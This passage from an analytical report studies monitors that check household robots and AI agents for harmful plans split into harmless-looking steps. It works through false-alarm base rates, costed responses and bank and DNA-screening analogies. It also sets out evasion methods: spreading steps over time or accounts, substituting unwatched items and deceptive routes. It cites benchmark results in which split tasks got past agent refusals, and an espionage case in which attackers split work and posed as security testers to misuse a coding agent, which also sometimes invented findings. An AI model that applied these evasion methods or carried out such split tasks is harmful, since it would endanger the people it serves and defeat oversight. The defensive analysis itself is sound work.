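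A three-second delay is much less serious for a plan spread over several commands, because the robot can wait before it pours the coffee. But a guard also needs the right information, and the larger model in Pu and colleagues' guard examines only the last two frames of video. In one case it missed a hazard because the important clue was in earlier frames. Such a guard would miss Monday's bleach, even if a faster version might catch a falling knife.

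A household robot may therefore need a fast check for sudden accidents and a slower one that judges what a series of commands is for. The slower check can run whenever a new command arrives, with the robot paused until the check finishes. It should also run before steps that are hard to undo, such as serving a drink, throwing something away or lighting the hob.

### From software agents to robots

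The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues is much larger and handles timing more carefully than anything available for decomposition attacks on robots. In its tests, reading the history improved detection, and judging the agent's actions gave better timing than judging the purpose of the conversation. Some of these findings should carry over to robots, because a robot's commands and plans are also text. A designer would therefore have reason to start with a robot monitor that reads the history and judges actions.

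The scores are unlikely to carry over to home robots. The same Gemma model wrote every agent's messages and simulated every tool, such as the email program. Its agents often explain what they are about to do, while a robot's log may contain only "pour; bottle 2; cup 3". Each trace is also complete and already joined together, whereas a home robot's monitor has to deal with mislabelled bottles, steps that people carry out by hand, and plans spread over several accounts. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results on their test don't show how well a monitor would detect an attacker who is deliberately trying to evade it.

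*SEAM* (2026), another recent test of software agents, has a design that robot researchers could copy. An agent works through 10 to 12 steps in two applications, and every screen looks harmless. The harm comes from combining a fact about a person with a fact about an object, and it happens at a final, irreversible confirmation. Each task has a harmless twin that differs only in one fact about the object. A kitchen version might use the same commands and the same type of cup in both tasks, with bleach in the cup in one task and water in the other. A monitor that stopped both tasks would get no credit for caution.

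Tests on robots are beginning to include longer histories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators. RoboRisk, a set of tests introduced in *LEASH* (2026), uses both a simulator and a physical robot. Sequential memory, one of its five categories, checks whether a robot uses what it remembers to avoid risks over a long series of tasks. To succeed fully, the robot has to stop harmful tasks in time and still complete the user's safe instructions.

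Software agents are also starting to control robots. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code on a robot arm. The agent reads files, emails and web pages, looks through the robot's camera, and writes a program for each movement. If it can't carry out an instruction safely, it should decline, or explain the risk and wait for confirmation, before the arm does anything unsafe. A monitor for such a robot would need a history of the emails and other material the agent has read, as well as the robot's earlier physical actions.

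## False alarms: how many, what they cost and how to respond

A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless plan in a hundred would do well in most tests of robots and software agents so far. The same error rate would cause more trouble for a robot maker, because nearly everything its robots do is harmless and could therefore set off a false alarm.

### A million robots

Suppose a maker has a million household robots in use, and its monitor judges one history per robot per day. One history in a million contains a harmful plan, so the fleet produces one such plan a day. The monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 0.95, close to the best results that Pramod and colleagues measured for decomposition attacks on software agents. All of these figures are assumptions, since nobody has data from a real fleet. On an average day they give:

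- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms;
- 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000, false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. Each household gets between three and four false alarms a year (365 × 0.01), which many people would put up with, but the maker has to deal with all 10,000 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 500 hours a day, or about 88 full-time staff. A reviewer would see one real case every 66 eight-hour shifts on average, or roughly every three months, and could easily dismiss it along with the false alarms.

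For one alarm in ten to be true, there can be at most nine false alarms for each true one. At an average of 0.95 true alarms a day, that allows 8.55 false alarms a day, so the false-positive rate has to fall to about 9 in a million. Reviewing the alarms would then take under half an hour a day. A monitor that judges each of thirty actions separately could raise only about one false alarm in 3.5 million actions.

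At the 10% ceiling in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the fleet would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. These would take 5,000 hours to review and would interrupt every home about once every ten days. The researchers use the ceiling to compare monitors, not as a recommendation, and they caution that good scores are not evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

### Why the base rate matters so much

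Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Precision is then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table keeps recall at 0.95 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision with a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate at which one alarm in ten is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | Any rate will do |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.86% |
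| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.086% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% | 0.00086% |

The first row resembles a balanced test set, in which half the examples are harmful. Pramod and colleagues' main set of decomposition attacks has 582 harmful traces and 583 harmless ones. A monitor that caught 94% of the harmful traces and flagged 10% of the others would have a precision of 90% on this set. In the fleet, the same monitor would be right about once in 106,000 alarms. Pramod and colleagues avoid scores based on precision because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark.

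People tend to overlook the base rate when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

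The paper then considers an imaginary office network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million log records a day, and there are two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 0.7 would reduce that share only to 58%, so the share depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. The robot fleet's base rate is one-twentieth of this network's.

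At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the network's alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when one went off. No one had yet tested this with intrusion alarms, but studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would lose all trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, one true alarm in ten is a low target for a robot monitor.

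Overall accuracy hides the problem completely. A monitor that never raised an alarm would judge 999,999 of every million histories correctly.

The real base rate for household robots is unknown. One harmful plan per million histories would mean 365 a year in a million homes, which is probably an overestimate if the monitor is meant to detect only deliberate poisoning and arson. Accidents, such as a robot pouring coffee into a cup that somebody left to soak, must be much more common. If one history in 10,000 contained a hazard of either kind, the same monitor's precision would rise about a hundredfold, to almost 1%, with no change to its error rates. This is a good reason to design the monitor to detect hazards instead of malicious intent.

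A very low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a monitor raises no alarms on *n* harmless histories, a tester can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. With 583 histories, that limit is 0.5%, which would still allow 5,000 false alarms a day in the fleet. To show that the rate is below 9 in a million, a tester needs about 330,000 harmless histories with no false alarms.

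The maker could collect that many in a day by running the monitor without letting it stop anything. Since nearly every alarm would be false, counting the alarms would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Recall is harder to measure this way, because the maker would have to wait for real attacks and find out about the ones the monitor missed.

### Harmless jobs that look dangerous

Some false alarms will come from mislabelled bottles and other errors in the record. Many others will come from jobs that resemble an attack even when the record is correct.

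| Job | What the robot does | What it resembles | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Puts descaler in a kettle, then boils water in it an hour later | Poisoning the tea | Whether it rinsed the kettle in between |
| Pest control | Mixes ant bait with sugar and leaves it on the floor | Poisoning a pet or a small child | Who can reach the dish |
| Cooking | Pours brandy into a hot pan and lights it | Arson | Whether a cook is standing at the stove |
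| Moving medicines | Crushes tablets and stirs them into yoghurt | Drugging someone | The prescription, and whether the person eating the yoghurt knows |
| Workshop jobs | Covers a smoke alarm, then sands a table | Preparing a fire | Whether it uncovers the alarm afterwards |

The monitor can wait before raising an alarm in the kettle case, because putting descaler in a kettle is normal. The danger begins only if the robot is about to boil drinking water in a kettle it hasn't rinsed. An alarm at that point would nearly always be justified, even if nobody meant any harm.

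Waiting doesn't help with the tablets. A carer may crush them because someone has trouble swallowing, and the prescription may exist only on paper. The monitor's record would look the same if the carer were secretly sedating that person. A better language model might judge the situation more sensibly, but it still wouldn't have the prescription.

Jobs like these also recur, so false alarms won't be spread evenly. If all 10,000 a day came from the 5% of households with the most unusual routines, each of those 50,000 homes would get one every five days, or 73 a year. The average across all households would still be only three or four a year, so the maker's statistics would look fine even though some customers found the robot close to unusable.

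The maker could let a household approve a routine, such as tablets in yoghurt at eight every morning. This would prevent many repeated alarms, but an attacker could disguise a harmful plan as an approved routine.

### Who bears the errors

When a false alarm stops the robot, someone who can reach the cupboard can finish the job by hand, but someone who can't get out of bed may have to go without a drink or medicine until a reviewer answers. Disabled users who depend on a robot are also likely to give it more commands, and more of these will involve medicines, food and personal care, so they would get more false alarms than other people.

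Suppose the chance of a false alarm depends on how much the robot does, and an average day's work carries a 1% chance. Someone who needs six times as much help would have a 5.9% chance each day, or about 21 false alarms a year.

Turning the monitor off for these users would be a poor solution. A person who relies on someone else for every meal has little chance of noticing if that person tampers with the food, so they may benefit more than anyone else from a working monitor. It would be better to design responses that still complete the task, such as bringing the drink in a different cup. Questions also need to suit people who have difficulty speaking, hearing or remembering.

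False alarms can also harm people who don't own the robot. A cleaner or paid carer could lose their job over an alarm about a bucket of bleach without seeing the record behind it. Guests and children lose protection if the owner gets tired of false alarms and switches the monitor off.

### What happens to banks' alarms

Banks have done this kind of monitoring for years. As with robot commands, most individual payments are ordinary. Software flags unusual transactions and staff review the alerts. If they can't find an innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the authorities.

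US institutions filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit. Only a small share of alerts lead to a report. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 US banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

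The institute represents banks, which would like lighter duties, but its staffing figures are a useful check on the fleet example. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on this work, or one for every 1,140 alerts a year. At that ratio, the robot maker would need about 3,200 staff, instead of 88, to handle its 3.65 million alarms a year. Bank staff also do other compliance work, so this estimate is too high. Still, three minutes is probably not enough for an alarm that requires real investigation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a later survey by the institute, which found that a completed report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

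European figures show a similar gap between reports and results. Europol found that authorities had investigated only 10% of the million suspicious transactions that banks reported in 2014, according to OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations*. In Germany, reports rose 41% to 374,693 in 2025, while the analyses that the financial intelligence unit passed on fell 24% to 67,024, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the 41,743 notices of case outcomes that prosecutors sent the unit, about 96% concerned dropped cases. The unit responds that its information often helps investigations into the underlying crime, and that it now concentrates on riskier cases.

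A low follow-up rate understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and they ran almost 64 million searches of its records in fiscal 2025. Of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who already appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% started from a filing. The database is therefore more useful for supporting investigations than for starting them. A robot's records could likewise help detectives investigate a poisoning, but records searched only afterwards would not prevent it.

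Reports based on a fixed threshold seem to be the least useful as alarms. Dutch institutions must report some transactions because of their size, such as credit card payments over €15,000, and others because they suspect a crime. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), reports based on size made up 60% of the more than 3 million reports but only about 13% of the 92,043 transactions that the unit declared suspicious. A report based on suspicion was about ten times as likely to be declared suspicious. In the United States, GAO, the government's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of cash-threshold reports through FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023. A robot that reported every use of more than a cup of bleach would probably also produce mostly unhelpful reports.

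### Crying wolf

Banks have a reason to report too many transfers as suspected money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that has uncertain evidence of whether a transfer is laundering, and a government that sees only whether the bank reported it. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transfer that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transfers that look less suspicious.

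Suppose 10 transfers in 1,000 are laundering and the bank's sign is right 90% of the time. The sign then flags 108 transfers, 9 of which are laundering. If the bank reports only these, the government finds laundering in about 8% of the cases it investigates. If a huge fine makes the bank report all 1,000, the reports include one more case of laundering, but the share falls to 1%, which is what the government would find by choosing transfers at random.

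Takáts points out that US fines and reports had both risen while money-laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimated laundering was stable. This fits the model but doesn't rule out other causes. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality cases. Pressure from regulators can evidently produce some useful reports as well as defensive ones.

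A robot maker could face the same incentives as the bank. If a court can hold it liable for failing to report a poisoning, but not for sending the police to a family that was descaling a kettle, its lawyers will advise it to report both. Customers would object to alarms that interrupt them, but they may never learn about reports that go straight to the police.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each suspicious-activity report, so that the bank bears some of the cost of a false one. Automation, however, encourages more reports by making them easier to write. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to guarantee more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones.

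### Matching the response to the risk

So far, a person has reviewed every alarm, which takes a lot of effort. A robot can often respond with something much easier, such as washing the cup.

Let *p* be the probability that a history is harmful, given everything the monitor has observed. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful plan that succeeds, *e* the share of this cost that a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response itself. The response is worth using if

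*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*eH*)

The costs in the table are invented. *H* is set at $100,000, an average over plans that would kill someone and plans that would only make someone ill. The costs of responses include inconvenience, waiting and lost privacy as well as money.

| Response | Cost *C* | Share of harm prevented *e* | Worth using if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
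| Wash or swap the cup | $0.10 | 90% | 1 in 900,000 |
| Ask the user | $0.25 | 30% | 1 in 120,000 |
| Delay the step | $1 | 20% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Refuse the step | $3 | 60% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Send it to a human reviewer | $10 | 80% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Report it to an authority | $2,000 | 50% | 1 in 25 |

In the earlier calculation, the robot that carried a bleached cup to the dining table had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being part of a poisoning. The expected harm is $100,000 / 18,000, or about $5.56. Washing the cup costs ten cents and prevents $5.00 of this harm. A human review would cost $10 and prevent $4.44, and a police report would cost $2,000 and prevent $2.78. Once the robot has washed the cup, only 56 cents of expected harm remain, so even asking a question would cost more than it could prevent.

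Cheap responses also make a poor monitor useful. With a 10% false-positive rate, washing a cup after each of the fleet's 100,000 daily alarms would cost $10,000 and prevent about $85,500 of harm. Human review of the same alarms would cost $1 million and prevent about $76,000. A monitor therefore needs several alarm thresholds, from a low one for washing a cup to a very high one for calling the police. Setting *H* at $1 million would lower all the thresholds tenfold without changing their order.

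Washing or swapping works only if the danger is in an object that the robot can make safe, and a poisoner can try again with another cup.

Asking the user does not always prevent harm, because the person who answers may be the attacker. It is better to ask whoever is about to drink, "This cup had bleach in it on Monday. Shall I use a clean one?" The value of *e* also falls with repetition, because people who get the same question every day will start answering yes without listening, much as Axelsson's security officer learns to ignore the alarms.

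Delay is useful mainly because more evidence may arrive. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it studies policies that include a waiting time.

Suppose a robot monitor acts only when two alarms both go off, each with a 1% false-positive rate and a recall of 0.95. If their errors were independent, the fleet's false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100 a day, while recall would fall only to 0.90. In practice, both alarms would often be wrong about the same crushed tablets, so the improvement would be smaller. Delay is also a bad choice when someone urgently needs medicine.

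A robot can refuse one step without affecting the rest of its work. For example, it can refuse to serve coffee in cup 3 and still make dinner. The user may then serve the coffee by hand, but the robot can at least warn them about what is in the cup when it refuses.

Human review makes more sense after these less disruptive responses have dealt with most cases. A reviewer can notice a pill box or a set of false teeth that explains the commands. But review shows a stranger the inside of somebody's home, and a user who needs the robot urgently shouldn't have to wait for the reviewer's decision.

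### Objections to reporting users

The case for reporting is that the other responses leave a determined attacker free to try again, perhaps without the robot. In 2015, a shop's report on a chemical sale helped German police prevent an attack. If a person openly asks a robot to poison their brother and then starts gathering the ingredients through innocent-sounding commands, it doesn't seem sufficient for the robot just to provide a clean cup.

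Most alarms won't be so clear. Even if one report in ten were correct, the fleet would wrongly report about 3,100 households a year to identify 347 harmful plans. The $2,000 in the table may also be far too low for a false report that leads to a police visit, a lasting record or an investigation into a parent's care of a child. At $20,000, the probability would have to exceed 40% for a report to be worthwhile. False reports also mostly harm people other than those whom correct reports protect, which a single average doesn't show.

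Takáts mentions a false report of money laundering against Bob Dole, the former US presidential candidate. Famous people can defend themselves publicly, but an ordinary family might never learn why officials had become interested in it. US banks are not allowed to tell customers they have been reported, although regulators said in September 2026 that banks can discuss the suspected fraud itself, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. Similar secrecy for robots would stop an attacker from learning about the report, but also stop an innocent person from explaining the ant bait.

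Reporting could also make the monitor less effective. People who fear that their robot will report them may switch off the monitor or do suspicious-looking jobs by hand, leaving gaps in the record. The police are also unlikely to arrive before the coffee is served, so the robot has to make the cup safe whether or not it reports.

A maker could reasonably limit reports to cases with strong evidence of a serious and continuing threat, and require a trained person to check each one first. It should normally tell the household what it has reported, unless doing so could endanger someone, since the person who asked for the bleach may read the message.

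## Evasion: what splitting, delay and substitution cost each side

The fleet example's recall of 0.95 is based on tests of software agents, which didn't include attackers who had studied the monitor and were trying to evade it. Such an attacker has four main options, each with drawbacks such as extra time, more steps that can go wrong or new traces. A robot maker can increase these drawbacks, but doing so usually burdens honest users too.

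| Evasion | What it costs the attacker | What raises that cost | What honest users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the steps over time | Somebody may disturb the preparations | A longer memory | More alarms over chores that match by chance |
| Spreading them over accounts or robots | Several identities to set up and keep apart | Better linking | Identity checks and mistaken links |
| Replacing a watched object or action | The substitute may work less well | Broader rules | More false alarms |
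| Doing the telling step by hand | Being there in person | Inspecting objects before use | Delays and more camera use |

### Waiting for the monitor to forget

An attacker who spreads a plan over weeks needs the monitor's record of the earlier steps to expire before someone in the household disrupts the plan. Suppose the plan depends on a cup with bleach in it, and there is a 20% chance each day that somebody washes the cup or throws it away. The cup then has a 51% chance of lasting three days, a 21% chance of lasting a week and about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting a month. Waiting gains the attacker nothing if the monitor keeps the cup flagged for as long as it contains bleach.

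Delay works better against a monitor that looks for suspicious combinations of actions, since its designer has to decide how far back it should look. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever two ordinary jobs happen in a certain order within *T* days, and each job comes up at random about once every 50 days. The first job then happens 7.3 times a year, and on average *T*/50 of the second job follow within the window. The expected number of chance matches per home per year is

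7.3 × *T*/50

If the rule requires three such jobs in order, the number is

7.3 × (*T*/50)² / 2

| Memory | Chance matches per home per year, two jobs | Chance matches per home per year, three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 1 week | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 30 days | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 13 | 12 |

Doubling the memory doubles the chance matches under a two-job rule and quadruples them under a three-job rule. Requiring a third job prevents most false alarms when the memory is short, but hardly any when it is 90 days. In a fleet of a million homes, extending the three-job rule from a week to 30 days would catch plans that take up to a month, but would also raise chance matches from about 72,000 to 1.3 million a year. Real chores aren't random, and people often do several cleaning jobs on the same day, so a short memory would probably produce more matches than the table shows.

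A monitor can also store only selected commands. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology, which safety-trained models mostly refused to answer, and had a weaker model split each one into innocent-looking questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the original questions correctly. The weaker model answered 50.6% correctly by using GPT-5's replies to the split questions in the best version of the attack.

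The simplest defence tested reads a window of a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 of them. It worked well when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the window. The second defence scores each request as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A language model then judges those 30 together.

Keeping a record of each user's most suspicious requests improved detection, especially with a more capable judge. For a small model trained on these attacks, the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.76 when judging single requests to 0.79 when judging users. For a larger model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But harmless filler still raised every classifier's false-positive rate considerably. One likely reason is that the 30 most suspicious of 400 requests will look worse than the 30 most suspicious of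 40. On a robot, this would cause more false positives for the disabled users who give the most commands.

A robot monitor could keep a similar short list alongside its marks on objects. The list would record a refused request for poison, which changes no object in the kitchen. It would be less useful for steps such as moving a cup, which would never score high enough to be listed.

### Three accounts and three possible links

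Brown and colleagues' defences assume that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one account. An attacker can spread a plan over several accounts, much as weapons buyers use front companies abroad.

Suppose each of three accounts gives one of the three commands in a harmful plan. For each pair of accounts, the monitor has a probability *p* of discovering that they belong together, independently of the other pairs. Any two links are enough to join all three accounts, because if the first belongs with the second and the second with the third, all three belong together. The probability of exactly two links is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability of all three is *p*³. Adding these gives

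P(all three joined) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This is 0.50 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.10 when *p* is 0.2. A monitor that catches 95% of the plans it receives whole would then catch about 10% of the plans split this way. If every attacker in the fleet example did this, the monitor would catch about 36 of the 365 harmful plans a year instead of 347.

The same calculation for two and four accounts shows when extra accounts help the attacker:

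| Probability *p* of linking a pair | Two accounts | Three accounts | Four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each new account makes the whole plan harder for the monitor to piece together when linking is weak, but gives the monitor more chances to detect it when linking is strong. Four accounts, for example, form six pairs, and a link between any two accounts may expose the rest. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore catches more plans and also removes the reason to use many accounts.

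The model leaves out that links often have a common cause, such as one payment card, and so tend to be found or missed together. If the monitor always found either all the links or none, the probability of joining the accounts would be *p*. The model also leaves out the possibility that the monitor does not need every step. Moving the cup to the table does no harm by itself, so joining the bleach account to the coffee account, either directly or through the third, would be enough. The probability of that is *p* + *p*² − *p*³, or 0.23 when *p* is 0.2.

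### What better linking costs

Robots in the same kitchen can often avoid the problem by sharing their marks for hazardous objects. Linking people matters more when the steps take place in different homes or involve different objects.

A maker could compare payment details, voices, home networks and the times of commands, or require proof of identity. Brown and colleagues point out that opening one account after another takes effort, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. They suggest companies may want to make disposable identities harder to get.

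Honest users would bear most of the inconvenience of identity checks. If proving one's identity takes two minutes, an attacker with three accounts spends six minutes, while a million honest owners together spend about 33,000 hours. The greater burden on the attacker is having to attach a name to each account, which should deter someone who hopes to escape suspicion. But this requirement would also shut out guests and people without identity papers.

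A monitor that links accounts will sometimes link the wrong ones. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so wrongly linking one unrelated pair in a billion would produce about 500 false links. Each would combine two strangers' histories, and one family's bleach and another's coffee could then look like parts of the same plan. A carer who works in five homes would also create links that are correct but misleading. It would be safer to compare accounts only when they share a home or a robot, and to search more widely only after strong evidence of a serious plan.

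### Split tasks on software agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by splitting up a harmful task when nobody links the subtasks. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for software agents, such as falsifying an audit log or stealing data. A language model split each task into about six subtasks. Three safety classifiers each judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless in isolation.

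The researchers gave each agent the whole task in one run and the subtasks in another. Between subtasks, they cleared the conversation to imitate an attacker using separate accounts, but kept the agent's changes to files and databases.

| Result | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six of the seven agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Fully completed, same six agents | At most 3% | 43–68% |
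| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

The six agents included two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so safety training in recent models hasn't solved the problem. An agent counted as refusing a split task if it refused any subtask.

Splitting a task still created more chances for it to be flagged or to fail. If a check flags 3% of subtasks, and its decisions are independent, it will flag at least one subtask in about 17% of six-part tasks. The agent can also make a mistake on any part. Among the split tasks that didn't fully succeed, mistakes accounted for 68% to 97% of failures, depending on the agent, and refusals accounted for the rest. A robot that completed each physical step 90% of the time would finish a six-step plan only 53% of the time, and a failed attempt might leave a spilled bottle on the floor.

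DecompBench measures the size of the gap, but it didn't test how much of it a monitor could close by reading the subtasks together. Only the changed files and databases connected one subtask to the next. Just as a mark on a cup can expose a poisoning, a check on their state might have exposed some of the plans without linking any accounts.

Attackers have also used splitting outside the laboratory. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing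 defences.

A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations where appropriate. The attackers also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes exaggerated or invented them.

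This case shows that a company can detect and disrupt a split attack, but the attackers' speed and volume made this one easier to detect. Three household commands between Monday and Thursday wouldn't stand out in that way. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts the group used or how it connected them, so we can't estimate *p* from this case. The case also doesn't show how many similar operations went unnoticed.

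### Substitutes and false trails

An attacker can also substitute something the monitor doesn't cover, as illegal drug makers do with designer precursors. Suppose ten substances in a home could be used to poison someone, and the monitor has a 90% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. An attacker who picks a substance at random has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor. But the chance that it covers all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰), so an attacker who knows its gaps has a 65% chance of getting past it. A recall figure based on randomly chosen hazards can therefore greatly overstate how well the monitor works against an informed attacker.

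Most of the attacker's effort here goes into finding the gap in the rules. A failed attempt leaves a refused command in the log, and a monitor can treat a series of refusals as evidence. The robot maker can also keep the details of its rules private. Secrecy makes refusals harder for honest users to understand, so the robot should explain the immediate danger, for example that a cup has had bleach in it. It doesn't need to disclose its full list of substances or its alarm threshold.

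People who work on DNA security face the same choice. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that include "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. They also want access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

Another form of substitution keeps the dangerous goal but makes the actions appear to serve a different one. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, calculated how much this lengthens routes on a map. They reversed Ramírez and Geffner's method of recognizing goals from detours to find routes that hide the destination from an observer for as long as possible. They tested 50 problems on video-game maps, each with one real destination and three false ones.

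| Route | Average cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 215.9 | None |
| Cheapest route that hides the goal for as long as possible | 248.7 | 15% |
| First to a false destination, then to the real one | 375.2 | 74% |

Hiding a destination therefore added fairly little distance. At first it often added none, because the direct route to one place is also a reasonable route to others. Masters and Sardina checked each route at several points before the stretch where any route would reveal the destination. A tenth of the way to that stretch, 78% of the direct routes still didn't single out the real destination, and halfway there 40% still didn't.

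The disguise has to end somewhere, and a short formula gives the distance. Let *a* be the cost of travelling from the start to the real goal, *b* the cost from the start to a false goal, and *c* the cost between the two goals. The observer compares how much of each journey remains with how long that journey was at the start. At a point between the goals, at distance *r* from the real one, the two look equally likely when *r* − *a* = (*c* − *r*) − *b*, which gives

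*r* = (*a* + *c* − *b*) / 2

If a robot starts 10 metres from both a dining table and a laundry basket, which are 4 metres apart, *r* is 2 metres. Once the robot is less than 2 metres from the table, the observer will think the table is the more likely goal, whatever route the robot took. With several false goals, the smallest value of *r* applies.

This calculation gives every goal the same prior probability and assumes an observer who doesn't expect deception. A suspicious observer would be harder to fool. But because poisoning is much rarer than cleaning, a poisoner starts with a large advantage and may not need a detour at all. The extra 15% is therefore unlikely to deter anyone. The result still favours putting the strictest check just before a step the robot can't undo, since disguise is least useful there. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues have extended deceptive planning from routes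 to other kinds of plans, scoring each by how much deception it achieves for its cost.

### Making the splitting an offence

Lawmakers can deter splitting by punishing it directly. US banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers avoided the reports by making several smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up a transaction for that purpose. This offence, called structuring, applies even if the customer earned the money honestly. Someone who makes two deposits of $9,000 because they sold two cars has not committed it, since they weren't trying to avoid a report.

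It helps prosecutors that they don't have to prove where the money came from or what it was for, only why the customer split it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

The offence has also hurt people with no other crime to hide. Shops and restaurants often deposit cash in modest amounts, and the US tax agency seized money from some small businesses that had earned it lawfully. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

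A similar offence for robot commands would be hard to apply. Nearly everyone gives a robot one job at a time, and there is no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold to make a smaller request look odd. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone divided the job to get past the monitor, and evidence that strong could often support the much more serious charge of attempted poisoning. The offence would be easier to apply where a robot has a published limit, such as a daily number of tablets, and someone repeatedly stays just below it across several accounts. Even then, that person might be a carer looking after several patients.

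### Watching for split DNA orders

Another approach is to make suppliers look for the pieces. Companies make synthetic DNA to sequences that researchers specify, and many screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that someone could split a dangerous sequence across several suppliers, because screening systems check orders individually and miss their overall purpose.

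The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), the policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a government institute has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

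Eight years of records would let a supplier or an investigator connect the pieces one customer ordered over a long period, but one supplier's records don't show what the customer bought elsewhere. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but says that someone could still buy short pieces from several companies. He also notes that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that proposals to deal with split orders commonly include information-sharing between suppliers.

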